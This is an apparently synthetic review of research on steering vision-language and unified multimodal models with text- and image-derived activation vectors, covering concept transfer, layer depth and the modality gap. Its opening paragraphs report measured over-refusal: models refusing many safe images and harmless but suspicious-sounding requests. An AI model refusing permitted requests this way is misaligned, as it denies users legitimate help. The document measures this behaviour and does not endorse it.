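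Training on harmful images doesn't necessarily solve the problem. With SASA, which uses such images in training, Gemma3 refused 90.0% of unsafe images but also 71.1% of safe ones.

False refusals may be much more common for harmless inputs that resemble harmful ones. In the blank-image test on Claude Sonnet 4.6, refusals of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests rose by 51 percentage points, while refusals of plainly neutral requests stayed at 2%. A test with only neutral requests would have missed this increase. Photographs of surgery, kitchen knives or scenes from war films would therefore be a harder test for MARS and ReGap than everyday pictures and exam questions.

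## Which concepts transfer from text to images, and which do not?

Emotion and colour transfer from text to images with almost no loss, while left versus right hardly transfers. In the broadest comparison, Zeng and colleagues (October 2026) tested eight concepts with the same method. They steered image generation, which is related to steering a model's answers about a photograph but is a different task.

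Image generation can test whether a vector affects more than word choice. When a steered VLM answers "happy", the vector may only have made that word more likely. A generated portrait doesn't need to contain any words, so the vector has to change the face. But steering can't change an existing photograph, so a vector that makes a model draw smiles might not make it misread a scowl in a photograph.

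### Eight concepts and three models

Four of the concepts occur naturally in both language and images: emotion (sad to happy), age, cleanness and chaos (peaceful to chaotic). The other four are more visual: size, depth (far to near), position (left to right) and colour (blue to red). For each concept, Zeng and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of sentences, such as "a chef is sad" and "a chef is happy", and made 100 pairs of images. To make an image pair, they generated a neutral picture and instructed an editing model to change it in each direction while leaving everything else alone. They inspected all the pairs and redid the few edits that failed.

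They then computed two vectors for each concept, one from text and one from images, in three unified multimodal models: UniAR (8 billion parameters), Emu3.5 (34 billion) and Liquid (7 billion). They injected each vector, without adapting it, while the model generated text and while it generated images. They used 20 neutral prompts per concept, such as a portrait of a person with a relaxed expression.

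Gemini 3.7 Flash, a Google model, judged the results. It compared the steered and unsteered outputs, in random order, and chose which showed more of one end of the scale, such as happiness. A correct choice scored 1, and a wrong choice or a tie scored 0. The end named in the question was picked at random, so the judge couldn't score well just by choosing the image that looked damaged. For example, if the vector pushed towards "happy" and the question was which face was sadder, the correct choice was the unsteered one.

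To check the judge, Zeng and colleagues had three people review each of 320 other pairs. The judge agreed with the majority with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If two raters would agree on 40% of pairs by chance, for example, a kappa of 0.62 means they agree on about 77%. This level of agreement is good enough to detect large differences between concepts, but not small ones.

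For each concept, Zeng and colleagues plotted the average score against steering strength and took the area under the curve (AUC), scaled to run from 0 to 1. Recovery on images is then

$$\text{Rec}_{\text{img}} = \frac{\text{AUC of the text-derived vector on images}}{\text{AUC of the image-derived vector on images}}$$

For text, the two vectors swap roles. Zeng and colleagues leave recovery blank when the score in the denominator is below 0.2, because the ratio would mean little.

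The recovery ratio compares text-derived and image-derived vectors over different ranges of strength. With all vectors scaled to length 1, the maximum strength on images was 15 for text-derived vectors and 10 for image-derived ones in UniAR, 5 and 1.5 in Emu3.5, and 1.5 and 0.5 in Liquid. A recovery of 1 therefore means that a text-derived vector can achieve as much as an image-derived one when it is allowed to be up to 3.3 times as strong.

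### Recovery by concept

The table gives average recovery across all three models and for UniAR alone. The UniAR figures are easier to interpret because its image-derived vectors steer images well.

| Concept | All models: text to images | All models: images to text | UniAR: text to images | UniAR: images to text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Age | 1.45 | 0.60 | 1.26 | 0.85 |
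| Cleanness | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 1.02 |
| Chaos | 1.06 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Size | 1.12 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| Depth | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 1.04 |
| Left–right | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.08 | – |
| Colour | 0.97 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Emotion is the only concept whose recovery averages above 0.9 in both directions, though its recovery on text ranges from 0.48 to 1.59 depending on the model and layers. Emotion vectors also transferred almost fully in the three VLMs that Xing and colleagues tested with photographs, so this result doesn't depend on image generation.

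Age has a recovery above 1 even in UniAR, possibly because the test prompts included objects such as a bike as well as people. The image pairs showed people with and without wrinkles and grey hair, and a vector for those features wouldn't do much to a bike. The sentence pairs were also about people, but the word "old" applies to objects too.

### When text-derived vectors beat image-derived ones

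Over all concepts and layers, text-derived vectors had an average recovery on images of 1.10 in Emu3.5 and 1.20 in Liquid. Weak image-derived vectors inflate the ratio in these two models. For example, a text-derived vector that scores 0.55 would have a recovery of 1.25 in Emu3.5, where image-derived vectors score 0.44 on average, but 0.66 in UniAR, where they score 0.83.

Noise explains part of the weakness. Zeng and colleagues split each set of pairs in half at random and computed a vector from each half. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.91 in nearly all cases, but only 0.45 to 0.84 for the image-derived emotion and left–right vectors in Emu3.5 and Liquid. More image pairs might improve those vectors but probably wouldn't help much with the other concepts, whose vectors were already stable.

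The image tokens may also matter, since Emu3.5 and Liquid use tokens designed to reconstruct pixels, while UniAR's come from a vision encoder aligned with language. Whatever the cause, text-derived vectors are the better ones to use in practice for steering images in Emu3.5 and Liquid, but this doesn't show that transfer works better in those models than in UniAR.

### Does size really transfer?

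Text-derived size vectors have an average recovery of 1.12 on images, but a second measurement gives reason for doubt. Zeng and colleagues made two edited versions of each unsteered image, one with a small object and one with a large object. They then used DreamSim, a learned measure of visual similarity, to measure which version the steered image resembled more. If steering works, the steered image should look more like the "large" version as the steering strength increases.

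In UniAR, this happened with text-derived vectors for every concept except left–right and size. In Liquid, the images were slightly closer to "large" at every steering strength, so steering can't explain the difference. The judge may have detected changes in size that DreamSim misses, but the evidence is weaker than a recovery of 1.12 suggests.

Image-derived size vectors clearly do badly on text, with a recovery of 0.32, and the image pairs may be the reason. The editing model made large objects tower over the scene and near objects fill most of the frame. Both edits enlarge the object and leave the background alone, so the size and depth vectors derived from these images may be similar. If the vision-language model treats both as nearness, the depth vector would work on text and the size vector would not, which fits their recoveries of 0.82 and 0.32. Comparing the two vectors directly would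 be an easy way to test this.

### Left and right: a failed vector or failed transfer?

A text-derived vector can fail on images because it never captured the concept, in which case it will also fail on text. Transfer has failed only if the vector steers text but not images. To tell these cases apart, we need a model in which the text-derived vector works on text and the image-derived vector works on images.

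For left and right, none of the three models had both a text-derived vector that worked on text and an image-derived vector that worked on images. In UniAR, the image-derived vector had moderate success on images, and the text-derived vector recovered less than 10% of its effect, but the text-derived vector also scored below 0.2 on text. In Emu3.5 and Liquid, the text-derived vector had a minor effect on text, but the image-derived vector scored below 0.2 on images. The average recoveries of 0.08 and 0.01 each cover only two of the nine combinations of model and layers, because Zeng and colleagues left the rest blank. Since the left–right vectors mostly failed even on the kind of data they came from, we don't know whether a good one would transfer.

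The method seems poorly suited to this concept because Zeng and colleagues compute an image-derived vector by averaging over all image tokens. Moving a flower from the left of the picture to the right changes which tokens represent it, but may hardly change the average. Liao and colleagues also ran classifiers on averaged image tokens, so the same loss of position information may have affected those classifiers.

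Injection has the same problem, since it adds one vector to every image token. This makes sense for "red", because every part of an object can become redder. But moving a flower to the left means adding it in one place and removing it from another, so the same vector would have to produce different changes at different positions.

This failure is consistent with the gains on spatial questions that Gan and colleagues found. Their vector represented position in general, and the model still had to use the picture to tell left from right. A vector can therefore help a model answer questions about position without being able to move an object. To connect the two results, one could inject a left-to-right vector into a VLM and count how often its answers change from "left" to "right".

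### Concepts that exist in only one modality

Zeng and colleagues also tried concepts that have no obvious counterpart in the other modality. They tested these concepts only in UniAR and mostly describe selected examples, so the results show what can happen but not how often.

One vector pointed from colloquial to formal language, for example from "I gotta go" to "I need to go". It worked as intended on text, reducing the number of contractions in messages to a friend from 49 to 0 over 20 prompts. On images, it produced suits, dress shoes, neatly stacked laundry and a plainly typeset menu, although none of the prompts mentioned clothing or formality. Reversing the vector made the scenes warmer and more cluttered.

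A vector from English to French sentences had a similar effect. Houses gained mansard roofs, a parked car became a vintage one, and signs and posters showed French-looking words that don't exist. Scenes that the prompt placed in East Asia stayed East Asian at every strength, so the vector filled in details the prompt had left open. A vector from English to Chinese mostly added lettering to the images.

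These results probably arise because the vectors include associations with subject matter, rather than because UniAR has found a visual equivalent of grammar. Formal writing is often about formal occasions, and French text is more often about France. If so, the formality vector should also make the model write about suits more often when it generates only text. The emotion and colour experiments could involve similar associations, but these matter less there because the word and the visible property mean the same thing.

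Some visual concepts affected text. Steering towards low image resolution made the model's descriptions shorter and vaguer, with phrases such as "a blurry view of the city". In the example that Zeng and colleagues measured, steering cut the description from 65 words to 36. Other vectors of the same size, including random ones, left the length between 57 and 73 words, so the shortening was specific to resolution. A motion-blur vector raised the probability of "blurry" after "the runner looks" from 6% to 99%.

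The vector for camera height moved the camera up and down very well in generated images but hardly affected text. Zeng and colleagues asked the model to complete "The shot was taken from" and compared the probabilities of "above" and "below". Without steering, "below" had 15% of their combined probability. Strong steering towards a low camera raised this share to 89%, while random vectors hardly changed it, but neither word became the model's most likely continuation. When they asked the model directly whether the shot was from above or below, its answer was "above" at every steering strength, and swapping the two words in the question had more effect than steering.

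Even this wider set leaves out concepts that lacked good image pairs. For first-person versus third-person viewpoint, the editing model produced only one usable pair in twelve, so Zeng and colleagues had to drop the concept before testing whether it transfers.

### Is transfer from images to text harder?

Averaged over the eight concepts, recovery is 1.04 from text to images and 0.68 from images to text. *Do Unified Multimodal Models Think in One Space?* (Wang and Li, 2026) found a stronger asymmetry. According to Zeng and colleagues, text-derived vectors in that work transferred well to image generation, but image-derived vectors had little effect on text.

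Differences between the models may partly explain these results. Wang and Li mainly studied BAGEL, which uses mostly separate weights to generate text and images. According to *UniSpace* (2026), BAGEL also represents images in two ways, with features from a vision encoder for understanding and compressed image codes for generation. The two pathways exchange information only through shared attention. In UniAR, which uses the same weights to generate text and images, vectors taken from images work well on text for every concept except size and left–right.

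Experiments on training also suggest that shared components matter. Kang and colleagues (2026) trained unified models on a skill in either image understanding or image generation and tested whether they also improved at the other. Models that shared all their layers and the visual encoder consistently did, while models with loosely connected parts improved little or not at all. However, sharing weights doesn't guarantee transfer. Wang and Li found limited transfer to text in models that generate text and images token by token, and Emu3.5 and Liquid transfer less to text than UniAR, even though they share weights.

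The methods also differ. Wang and Li started from short text inputs even for their image vectors, while Zeng and colleagues used edited pictures. Wang and Li also measured answers to closed questions rather than free descriptions. The camera-height vector changed probabilities without changing the answer, so the choice of measure could explain some of the disagreement.

### Image-derived vectors in ordinary VLMs

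Vectors derived from images can change what ordinary VLMs write, and emotion again works best. In *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026) steered the descriptions of six VLMs using vectors from pairs of images with and without a concept. When they steered at the best layer, GPT-4o found the concept in 75% of the descriptions for emotions and 59% for objects, but in only about 25% for visual styles and abstract concepts such as justice.

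Deng and colleagues read the activation at the last token of the prompt, after the model has processed the image and an instruction such as "Describe the emotional atmosphere of the image", and just before it writes its answer. The vector may therefore already be in a form suited to producing text, so their experiment isn't a full test of transfer from image tokens to text tokens.

The scoring may also favour emotions. A description counted as a success if the unsteered version already contained the concept and the steered version kept it. Many photographs suggest awe or excitement without any steering, but few suggest justice.

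It can be hard to make a model describe an object that isn't in the picture. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, object vectors multiplied the unnormalised probability of the object's name by up to 50 billion, compared with about 560 for emotion words. Yet the objects appeared in 64% of descriptions and the emotions in 79%. Deng and colleagues suggest that an injected object often conflicts with its context, while an emotion blends in. For example, almost any street could be described as frightening, but mentioning a cat would be wrong if the picture didn't contain one. The same conflict may help explain why text-derived vectors failed to make Gemma-3-27B report objects in a plain gray image.

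A vector can also change what a model describes without changing how it solves a problem. Deng and colleagues built one from geometry diagrams with and without the extra lines that help solve the problem. Injecting it made words such as "parallel" more likely, but not words such as "connect" or "extend", which describe drawing a line. It did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three models they tested.

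## At which layers does transfer work or fail?

Text-derived vectors can change a VLM's answers about images when researchers add them to the image tokens near the middle of the network, or as late as about two-thirds of the way through. Changes to the image tokens have much less effect in roughly the last quarter of the layers, although some methods detect concepts most easily there.

No single experiment fully answers this question. Xing and colleagues tested text-derived vectors at only one depth, and their comparison across depths used image-derived vectors. Zeng and colleagues compared text-derived vectors across depths, but used them to steer image generation. Gan and colleagues tuned the layer for each task. *Through the LENS* (Kachko, Lapid and colleagues, 2026) compared three depths in each of two VLMs, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. Its method, LENS, groups similar activations into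 neighbourhoods and steers by moving an activation towards the centre of one.

Relative depth in the table is the layer's number divided by the number of layers.

| Work | Model | What is injected | Where | Relative depth | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan and colleagues | PaliGemma2-10B | Text-derived colour vectors | Image tokens | 0.40–0.48 | Answers shift to the intended colour |
| Xing and colleagues | Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Ministral-3 | Text-derived emotion vectors | Image tokens | 0.67 | Nearly full transfer |
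| Xing and colleagues | Same three | Image-derived emotion vectors | Image tokens | 0.25–0.86 | Strongest at 0.25–0.50, weakest at 0.86 |
| Zeng and colleagues | UniAR, Emu3.5, Liquid | Text-derived vectors | Generated image tokens | 0.25–0.75 | Highest average recovery near 0.50 |
| Zeng and colleagues | UniAR | Image-derived vectors | Text tokens | 0.25–0.75 | Highest average recovery near 0.25 |
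| Zeng and colleagues | Emu3.5, Liquid | Image-derived vectors | Text tokens | 0.25–0.75 | Highest average recovery near 0.75 |
| Kachko and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 | Centres of text neighbourhoods | Image tokens | 0.25 | Almost as good as image neighbourhoods |
| Kachko and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5, Qwen3-VL | Centres of neighbourhoods | Image tokens | 0.91 and 0.75 | Mostly fails |

Xing, Zeng, Kachko and their colleagues changed the layer that supplied the vector and the layer that received it together. A weak result at layer 31 could therefore mean that layer 31 gives a poor vector, or that a change made there comes too late to affect the output. Injecting a layer 18 vector at layer 31, and a layer 31 vector at layer 18, would help separate the two explanations.

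### Emotion vectors work best in the first half

In an appendix, Xing and colleagues repeated the RAF-DB test with image-derived vectors at five depths, including the two-thirds depth used in their main tests. The table shows how much the log-probability of the injected emotion rose relative to the average of the other five emotions.

| Relative depth | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 | Ministral-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
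| About 0.25 | 9.58 | 1.93 | 2.30 |
| About 0.40 | 9.45 | 2.12 | 2.78 |
| 0.50 | 9.23 | 2.77 | 2.34 |
| About 0.67 | 6.89 | 2.28 | 1.46 |
| About 0.86 | 1.30 | 0.37 | 0.85 |

The effect at the depth used in the main tests was 18% to 47% smaller than at the best depth, so those tests understate what the image-derived vectors can do. In Qwen3-VL, the injected emotion rose by a similar amount (5.3 to 6.0) at the first four depths. Injecting at earlier layers worked better because the competing emotions fell more, by 3.95 at a depth of 0.25 compared with 1.55 at 0.67.

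At a relative depth of 0.86, the injected emotion rose by only 1.19, making the word about three times more likely instead of about 210 times. Xing and colleagues scaled the vectors to the typical activation length at each layer, so vectors too short for the later layers don't explain the drop.

Text-derived vectors may follow the same pattern, since they worked about as well as image-derived ones at 0.67. But they could differ in the early layers, where the model has had little chance to combine a story's words into an emotion.

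### Early, middle and late layers in image generation

Zeng and colleagues injected vectors into ranges of layers centred at about a quarter, half and three-quarters of the network's depth. In UniAR, which has 36 layers, these were layers 7–10, 16–19 and 25–28. The table gives the average recovery over all the concepts they could score.

| Model | Transfer | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
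| UniAR | Text to images | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Emu3.5 | Text to images | 1.15 | 1.23 | 0.95 |
| Liquid | Text to images | 1.07 | 1.29 | 1.24 |
| UniAR | Images to text | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Emu3.5 | Images to text | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Liquid | Images to text | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.91 |

The averages match the results for individual concepts, apart from rounding, but comparing them can mislead because they don't always cover the same concepts. In UniAR, transfer from text to images is weaker in the late layers, although the averages are about equal at all three depths. The early and middle averages include left–right, which has a recovery below 0.1, and the late average doesn't. Without left–right, the averages are 0.93, 0.95 and 0.80. The recovery for chaos, for example, falls from 0.77 in the middle layers to 0.46 in the late ones.

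The late peak for transfer to text in Emu3.5 comes almost entirely from emotion, with a recovery of 1.59, and colour, with 1.81. The other five concepts that have a score at every depth average 0.51 in the early layers, 0.47 in the middle and 0.54 in the late ones. In Liquid, the late improvement is much broader, and only size gets worse between the middle and late layers. Recovery rises from 0.21 to 1.08 for age, from 0.44 to 1.11 for cleanness and from 0.59 to 1.12 for depth.

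Even a broad rise in recovery could come from weaker native vectors rather than better transfer. Zeng and colleagues also chose the range of steering strengths by testing the middle layers, then used it at every layer, so it may have suited the early and late layers less well.

The models' different image tokens may explain why transfer peaks at different layers. UniAR's language-aligned tokens may carry concepts in a usable form from the first layers. Emu3.5 and Liquid use pixel-based tokens, so they may need many layers to form concepts such as "old" or "dirty". This explanation fits Liquid well but Emu3.5 less well, since most of Emu3.5's concepts transfer to text about equally badly at every layer.

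### Where text and images share neighbourhoods

LENS shows how the separation between text and image activations changes with depth in ordinary VLMs. Kachko and colleagues collected activations from images and their captions, in similar numbers from image and text tokens. They fitted 8,192 neighbourhoods at each layer, each with a centre and ten directions in which activations vary around it. They classed a neighbourhood as mixed if images and text each supplied more than 20% of its activations.

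| Relative depth | Mixed in LLaVA-1.5 | Mixed in Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 (layer 8) | 464 (layer 9) |
| 0.50 | 55 (layer 16) | 61 (layer 18) |
| 0.75 | – | 128 (layer 27) |
| 0.91 | 472 (layer 29) | – |

In LLaVA-1.5, text and images start apart and gradually mix. In Qwen3-VL, they mix early, separate again and then partly recombine. Both patterns stayed the same when Kachko and colleagues moved the 80% threshold to values between 70% and 90%.

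Kachko and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-VL mixes image and text information early because DeepStack adds image features at the model's first three layers, while LLaVA-1.5 receives the image only at the input. This is plausible, but the two models also differ in their backbones and training, so comparing them can't isolate the cause. InternVL3.5 would be useful to test because it has a Qwen3-based backbone but no DeepStack. If it also mixed them early, DeepStack would probably not be the reason.

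Mixed neighbourhoods also make up less than 6% of the total, even where they are most common. Some clearly group a concept across the two modalities, such as one in Qwen3-VL that contains pictures of polar bears and the words for them. But another in the same model is labelled as a word pattern, the use of "so" in various contexts, so sharing a neighbourhood doesn't guarantee a shared visual concept.

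### Text activations at image positions

To test whether the neighbourhoods affect the model's output, Kachko and colleagues moved activations towards a neighbourhood's centre $\mu$:

$$h' = (1-\alpha)h + \alpha\mu$$

Unlike adding a vector, this also removes part of the original activation. At $\alpha$ = 0.8, the highest strength tested, only 20% of it remains.

When Kachko and colleagues steered image tokens, they gave the model a plain gray image. A language model then scored the output from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the concept and from 0 to 2 for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is high only if both are high. For each concept, they kept the score at the best steering strength, then took the median over concepts.

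They compared LENS with two methods that add a vector. One used a sparse autoencoder trained on both text and images. The other used the usual kind of text-derived vector, the mean difference between 72 sentences about the concept and 72 neutral ones. The table gives the scores for LLaVA-1.5.

| Layer | Tokens steered | Type of neighbourhood | LENS | Sparse autoencoder | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
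| 8 | Image | Image | 1.31 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| 8 | Image | Text | 1.24 | – | – |
| 8 | Text | Image | 0.92 | – | – |
| 16 | Image | Image | 1.26 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| 16 | Text | Text | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| 16 | Text | Image | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.41 |

The second row is the most relevant to transfer from text to images. At layer 8 of LLaVA-1.5, no neighbourhood contained both text and images, yet moving image tokens towards a text neighbourhood worked almost as well as moving them towards an image one. Text activations can therefore have their intended effect at image positions even when text and images occupy separate regions.

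Adding a text-derived vector to image tokens may not change how the model interprets the picture. If the vector makes up most of a token's activation, later layers may process that token as a word. That would explain how the model can mention a concept when the image is plain gray, but such a result is little evidence of whether the vector can make the model interpret a frown as a smile.

The text-derived mean-difference vectors failed at the image tokens, scoring 0.09 and 0.19. Forty people also rated a sample of the outputs, with similar results. Their median rating was 0.30 for the mean-difference vectors, 1.64 for LENS and 1.43 for asking the model to discuss the concept.

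The vectors themselves were probably part of the problem, since they reached only 0.41 even at text tokens. Kachko and colleagues made the sentences by inserting automatically generated descriptions of the neighbourhoods into fixed templates. Vectors from natural sentences about rockets or polar bears might have done better. Still, the result agrees with the earlier failures of text-derived vectors at the image tokens of LLaVA-NeXT and Gemma-3-27B.

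LENS also became unreliable at the deepest layers tested, where steering only the image tokens mostly failed (layer 29 of LLaVA-1.5 and layer 27 of Qwen3-VL). Of the three layers tested in LLaVA-1.5, layer 29 had by far the most mixed neighbourhoods of text and images, and it was also the worst for steering through the image.

### Do text and images align at layer 1 or only later?

*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (Wybitul, Rando and colleagues, 2026) found that text and image representations match almost from the first layer in Gemma 3 4B. Several other researchers have concluded that the two start to match only in the middle or late layers.

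They took the activation for a word such as "Jupiter" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other words. Then they adjusted the pixels of a gray image until the change in its activations pointed in the same direction as this difference. If an unrelated model could recognise the resulting image as Jupiter, the word's activation must have contained information about what Jupiter looks like.

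At layer 1, GPT-5 recognised more than 50% of the animals, 70% of the seasons and 50% of the activities when told the category. The animals are better evidence than the seasons, because there are only four seasons and random guessing would get about 25% of them right. Animals were also the only category that GPT-5 recognised reliably without being told the category. Some of the images showed the written word instead of the thing itself, which suggests that even the first layer connects printed words in images with ordinary text tokens.

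The search in this test can miss a suitable image, so a failure is hard to interpret. A success shows only that at least one suitable image exists, and ordinary photographs may still not match the word. Wybitul and colleagues also compared the words "apple" and "orange" with 100 photographs of each fruit. In the early and late layers of Gemma 3 4B, each word was more similar to photographs of its own fruit than to photographs of the other.

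Early alignment is compatible with the evidence for late alignment because the methods measure different things. Wybitul and colleagues discuss two earlier approaches:

- Neo and colleagues (2025) turned image tokens into words using the model's final word-scoring step. This step works on the output of the last layer, so it can easily miss a concept that the early layers represent in another form.
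- Venhoff and colleagues (2025) took sparse autoencoders trained on text and measured how well they could reconstruct image activations. A large constant difference between text and images could make the reconstruction poor, even if "Jupiter" changed both kinds of activation in the same way.

Comparing the original text and image activations can miss a concept they share, because the two modalities have different averages. Suppose an average word has the activation (10, 0), an average image has (0, 10), and Jupiter adds (1, 1) to either. The word "Jupiter" is then at (11, 1) and a picture of Jupiter at (1, 11), so their cosine similarity is only 0.18. After subtracting each modality's average, both are (1, 1). Wybitul and colleagues made this kind of correction.

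Images and text also differ in how much processing they have had when they reach the language model. The vision encoder has already analysed the picture, while a word starts as a fixed embedding and gains its meaning in context over several layers. *Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Krojer and colleagues that image tokens at the input resemble text tokens from later layers more than those from early ones. If so, comparing text and images at the same early layer would understate how text-like the image tokens already are.

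If this is right, researchers may be injecting text-derived vectors at the wrong layers. A text vector taken from a middle layer might work better on image tokens at an early layer than a text vector taken from that same early layer. The experiments in the table above don't test this.

Alignment doesn't always grow steadily with depth. In Gemma 3 4B, almost no images were recognisable at layers 15 and 20, and only a few categories partly recovered at layers 25 and 30. In roughly the same middle layers, the words "apple" and "orange" were both more similar to random noise than to photographs of either fruit. Wybitul and colleagues found no such collapse when they tested InternVL 3 8B on animals, so it may be specific to Gemma.

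The middle layers can also appear unaligned because the measure misses the alignment. Kachko and colleagues tried to match 1,000 kinds of object across pictures, printed names and text. In several middle-layer tests, cosine similarity between the original activations ranked the correct match first only 0.4% to 0.7% of the time, close to the 0.1% expected by chance. When they described each activation by its neighbourhoods and its position within them, the success rate was above 27%.

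### Why a readable concept may not be steerable

A vector added to the image tokens affects the answer only if attention in a later layer carries the change to the text positions. Once the image information needed for the answer has reached those positions, changing the image tokens has no effect, even though a researcher can still find the concept in them.

We can express this with a simple model. Let $q_\ell$ be the quality of the vector at layer $\ell$, and let $a_m$ be the share of the image information that layer $m$ carries to the text. The effect of the vector is then roughly proportional to

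$$q_\ell \sum_{m>\ell} a_m.$$

The sum can only shrink as $\ell$ increases, because fewer layers remain to carry the change. Suppose the vector's quality is 0.5 at layer 9, 0.8 at layer 18 and 0.9 at layer 27, and that 100%, 60% and 10% of the transfer remains at those layers. Multiplying the two gives effects of 0.50, 0.48 and 0.09, so injecting the vector at layer 27 has very little effect even though its quality is highest there. These numbers are invented, but they roughly match the pattern that Xing and colleagues found in Qwen3-VL.

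Shanbhag and colleagues provide more direct evidence from PaliGemma-3B, which has 18 layers. They asked the model how many objects were in a picture and replaced its activations in layers 15–17 with those from layers 2–4. They measured the change in the model's output with the KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical. The average divergence was 34.23 when they replaced the activations of the text tokens, but only 0.20 when they replaced those of the image tokens. When they put the early image activations into the middle layers instead, the divergence was 0.89.

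Shanbhag and colleagues conclude that image representations hardly change as they pass through the network. This fits the first ten layers, where the image tokens stay very similar from one layer to the next. But it doesn't explain the late-layer result very well, because they also measured large updates to the image tokens in layers 15–17. A likelier explanation is that the model makes little use of the image tokens by then. Replacing the tokens with noise would test this better than replacing them with early activations, which still contain a usable version of the picture.

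The model may collect plenty of visual information before layer 16, although their attention measurements seem to suggest that it consults the image late. The average attention to an image token is low for most of the network and peaks at layer 16, but with 1,024 image tokens, even a very small average can add up to a large share of the total. The earlier experiment on LLaVA-NeXT supports this interpretation, since erasing all the image tokens after layer 12 left its descriptions coherent.

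The model may also represent a concept at the image tokens but use it differently there than in text. According to Zeng and colleagues' summary, Nikankin and colleagues (2025) found that VLMs often use separate internal circuits for the text and image versions of a task. A text-derived vector could then match the image representation well without affecting the components that produce the answer.

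Conversely, a vector can steer effectively at a layer where its meaning can't yet be read as words. At layer 18 of Qwen3-VL, the final word-scoring step didn't yet link the image-derived anger vector to anger. Yet on average, the image-derived vectors steered emotions more selectively there than at layer 24, so the later layers could evidently use these directions.

The need for later layers to read the image tokens also explains why late injection fails in VLMs but works in image generation. A unified model generates each new piece of an image at the position where the vector is added, so the change can reach the output without attention carrying it to another position. The same is true of steering generated text, as in the late-layer transfer from images to text in Liquid. Success in the late layers of a unified model is therefore no reason to expect late injection at image tokens to work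 in a VLM.

If this explanation is right, a text-derived emotion vector applied at a depth of 0.86 in Qwen3-VL should have little effect at the image tokens but a large one at the opening words of the answer. This would be easy to test. If the vector had little effect in both places, the problem would more likely be the vector itself.

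## Why do text and image vectors for the same concept point in different directions?

Text and image vectors for the same concept differ partly because stories and pictures express it differently, and partly because models relate concepts to each other somewhat differently in text and in images. The modality gap is large, but a gap that is the same for every input can't change the direction of a steering vector. For emotions in VLMs, the text and image vectors still have a cosine similarity of typically about 0.25, which is far too high to be chance.

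### How different are the directions?

Xing and colleagues made 36 comparisons between text and image vectors, using three collections of stories, four collections of images and three VLMs. The image collections are RAF-DB, AffectNet, a set of computer-generated portraits and a set of computer-generated scenes with an emotional atmosphere. Each comparison gives a cosine averaged over six emotions, and all 36 averages lie between 0.15 and 0.31. A cosine of 0.25 corresponds to an angle of about 76 degrees.

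The cosine similarity between text and image vectors varies much more in the unified models of Zeng and colleagues. The table shows the values for the middle layers.

| Concept | UniAR | Emu3.5 | Liquid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Emotion | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Age | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Cleanness | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Chaos | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Depth | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.08 |
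| Size | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Left–right | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Colour has the highest value in all three models. Emotion has a high value only in UniAR, perhaps because of its language-aligned image tokens.

To judge these numbers, we need to know what cosine two unrelated vectors would have. Take a random vector of length 1 in $d$ dimensions. Its cosine with any fixed direction is just its coordinate along that direction. The squares of its $d$ coordinates add up to 1, so each square is $1/d$ on average. Positive and negative coordinates are equally likely, so the average cosine is 0 and the standard deviation is

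$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

All three VLMs that Xing and colleagues compared have a width of $d$ = 4,096, so the standard deviation of the cosine between random vectors is 1/64, or about 0.016. A cosine of 0.25 is therefore 16 standard deviations from zero, and even their lowest value, 0.15, is more than nine. The 0.02 for emotion in Liquid is only about one standard deviation from zero.

Random vectors are a lenient baseline, though. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, so two unrelated concepts could have a cosine well above 0.016. Comparing mismatched concepts, such as the text vector for anger and the image vector for happiness, is a stricter test. Xing and colleagues subtract the mean over all six emotions, so the six vectors in each set roughly cancel when added together. The average cosine over all 36 text-image pairs must then be close to zero. If the six matching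 pairs average 0.25, the 30 mismatched pairs must average about −0.05. The similarity therefore depends on the emotion and can't come from something all the emotion vectors share.

Wybitul and colleagues made this comparison directly in their apple-and-orange test. In InternVL 3 8B, matching words and photographs were more similar than mismatched ones in the early, middle and late layers. In their main model, Gemma 3 4B, the cosines themselves changed erratically from layer to layer and were sometimes negative. A cosine from one layer can therefore mislead unless we also know the cosine for mismatched pairs.

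### Why the modality gap isn't the cause

Suppose that an image's activation is $Ah + g$, where $h$ is the activation for a matching sentence, $A$ is a matrix and $g$ is a constant offset. As in the simpler case without $A$, the offset cancels:

$$(Ah^{+} + g) - (Ah^{-} + g) = A(h^{+} - h^{-}).$$

If the offset were the only difference between text and images, $A$ would leave the vectors unchanged and the cosine would be 1. A low cosine means something else differs too. For example, $A$ might rotate the vectors or stretch some directions more than others, or no single matrix might fit every concept.

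Text and image vectors can be far apart even when the directions between concepts partly agree. In UniAR's middle layers, the average happy image is 53 times as far from the average happy sentence as from the average sad image. Yet the sad-to-happy direction in text has a cosine of 0.47 with the one in images.

The factor of 53 depends on both the size of the gap and how little the happy and sad images differ. Editing an expression changes only a small part of the picture, whereas the depth edits change most of the frame and give a factor of only 7. Even for depth, the text and image averages are much farther apart than the two image averages.

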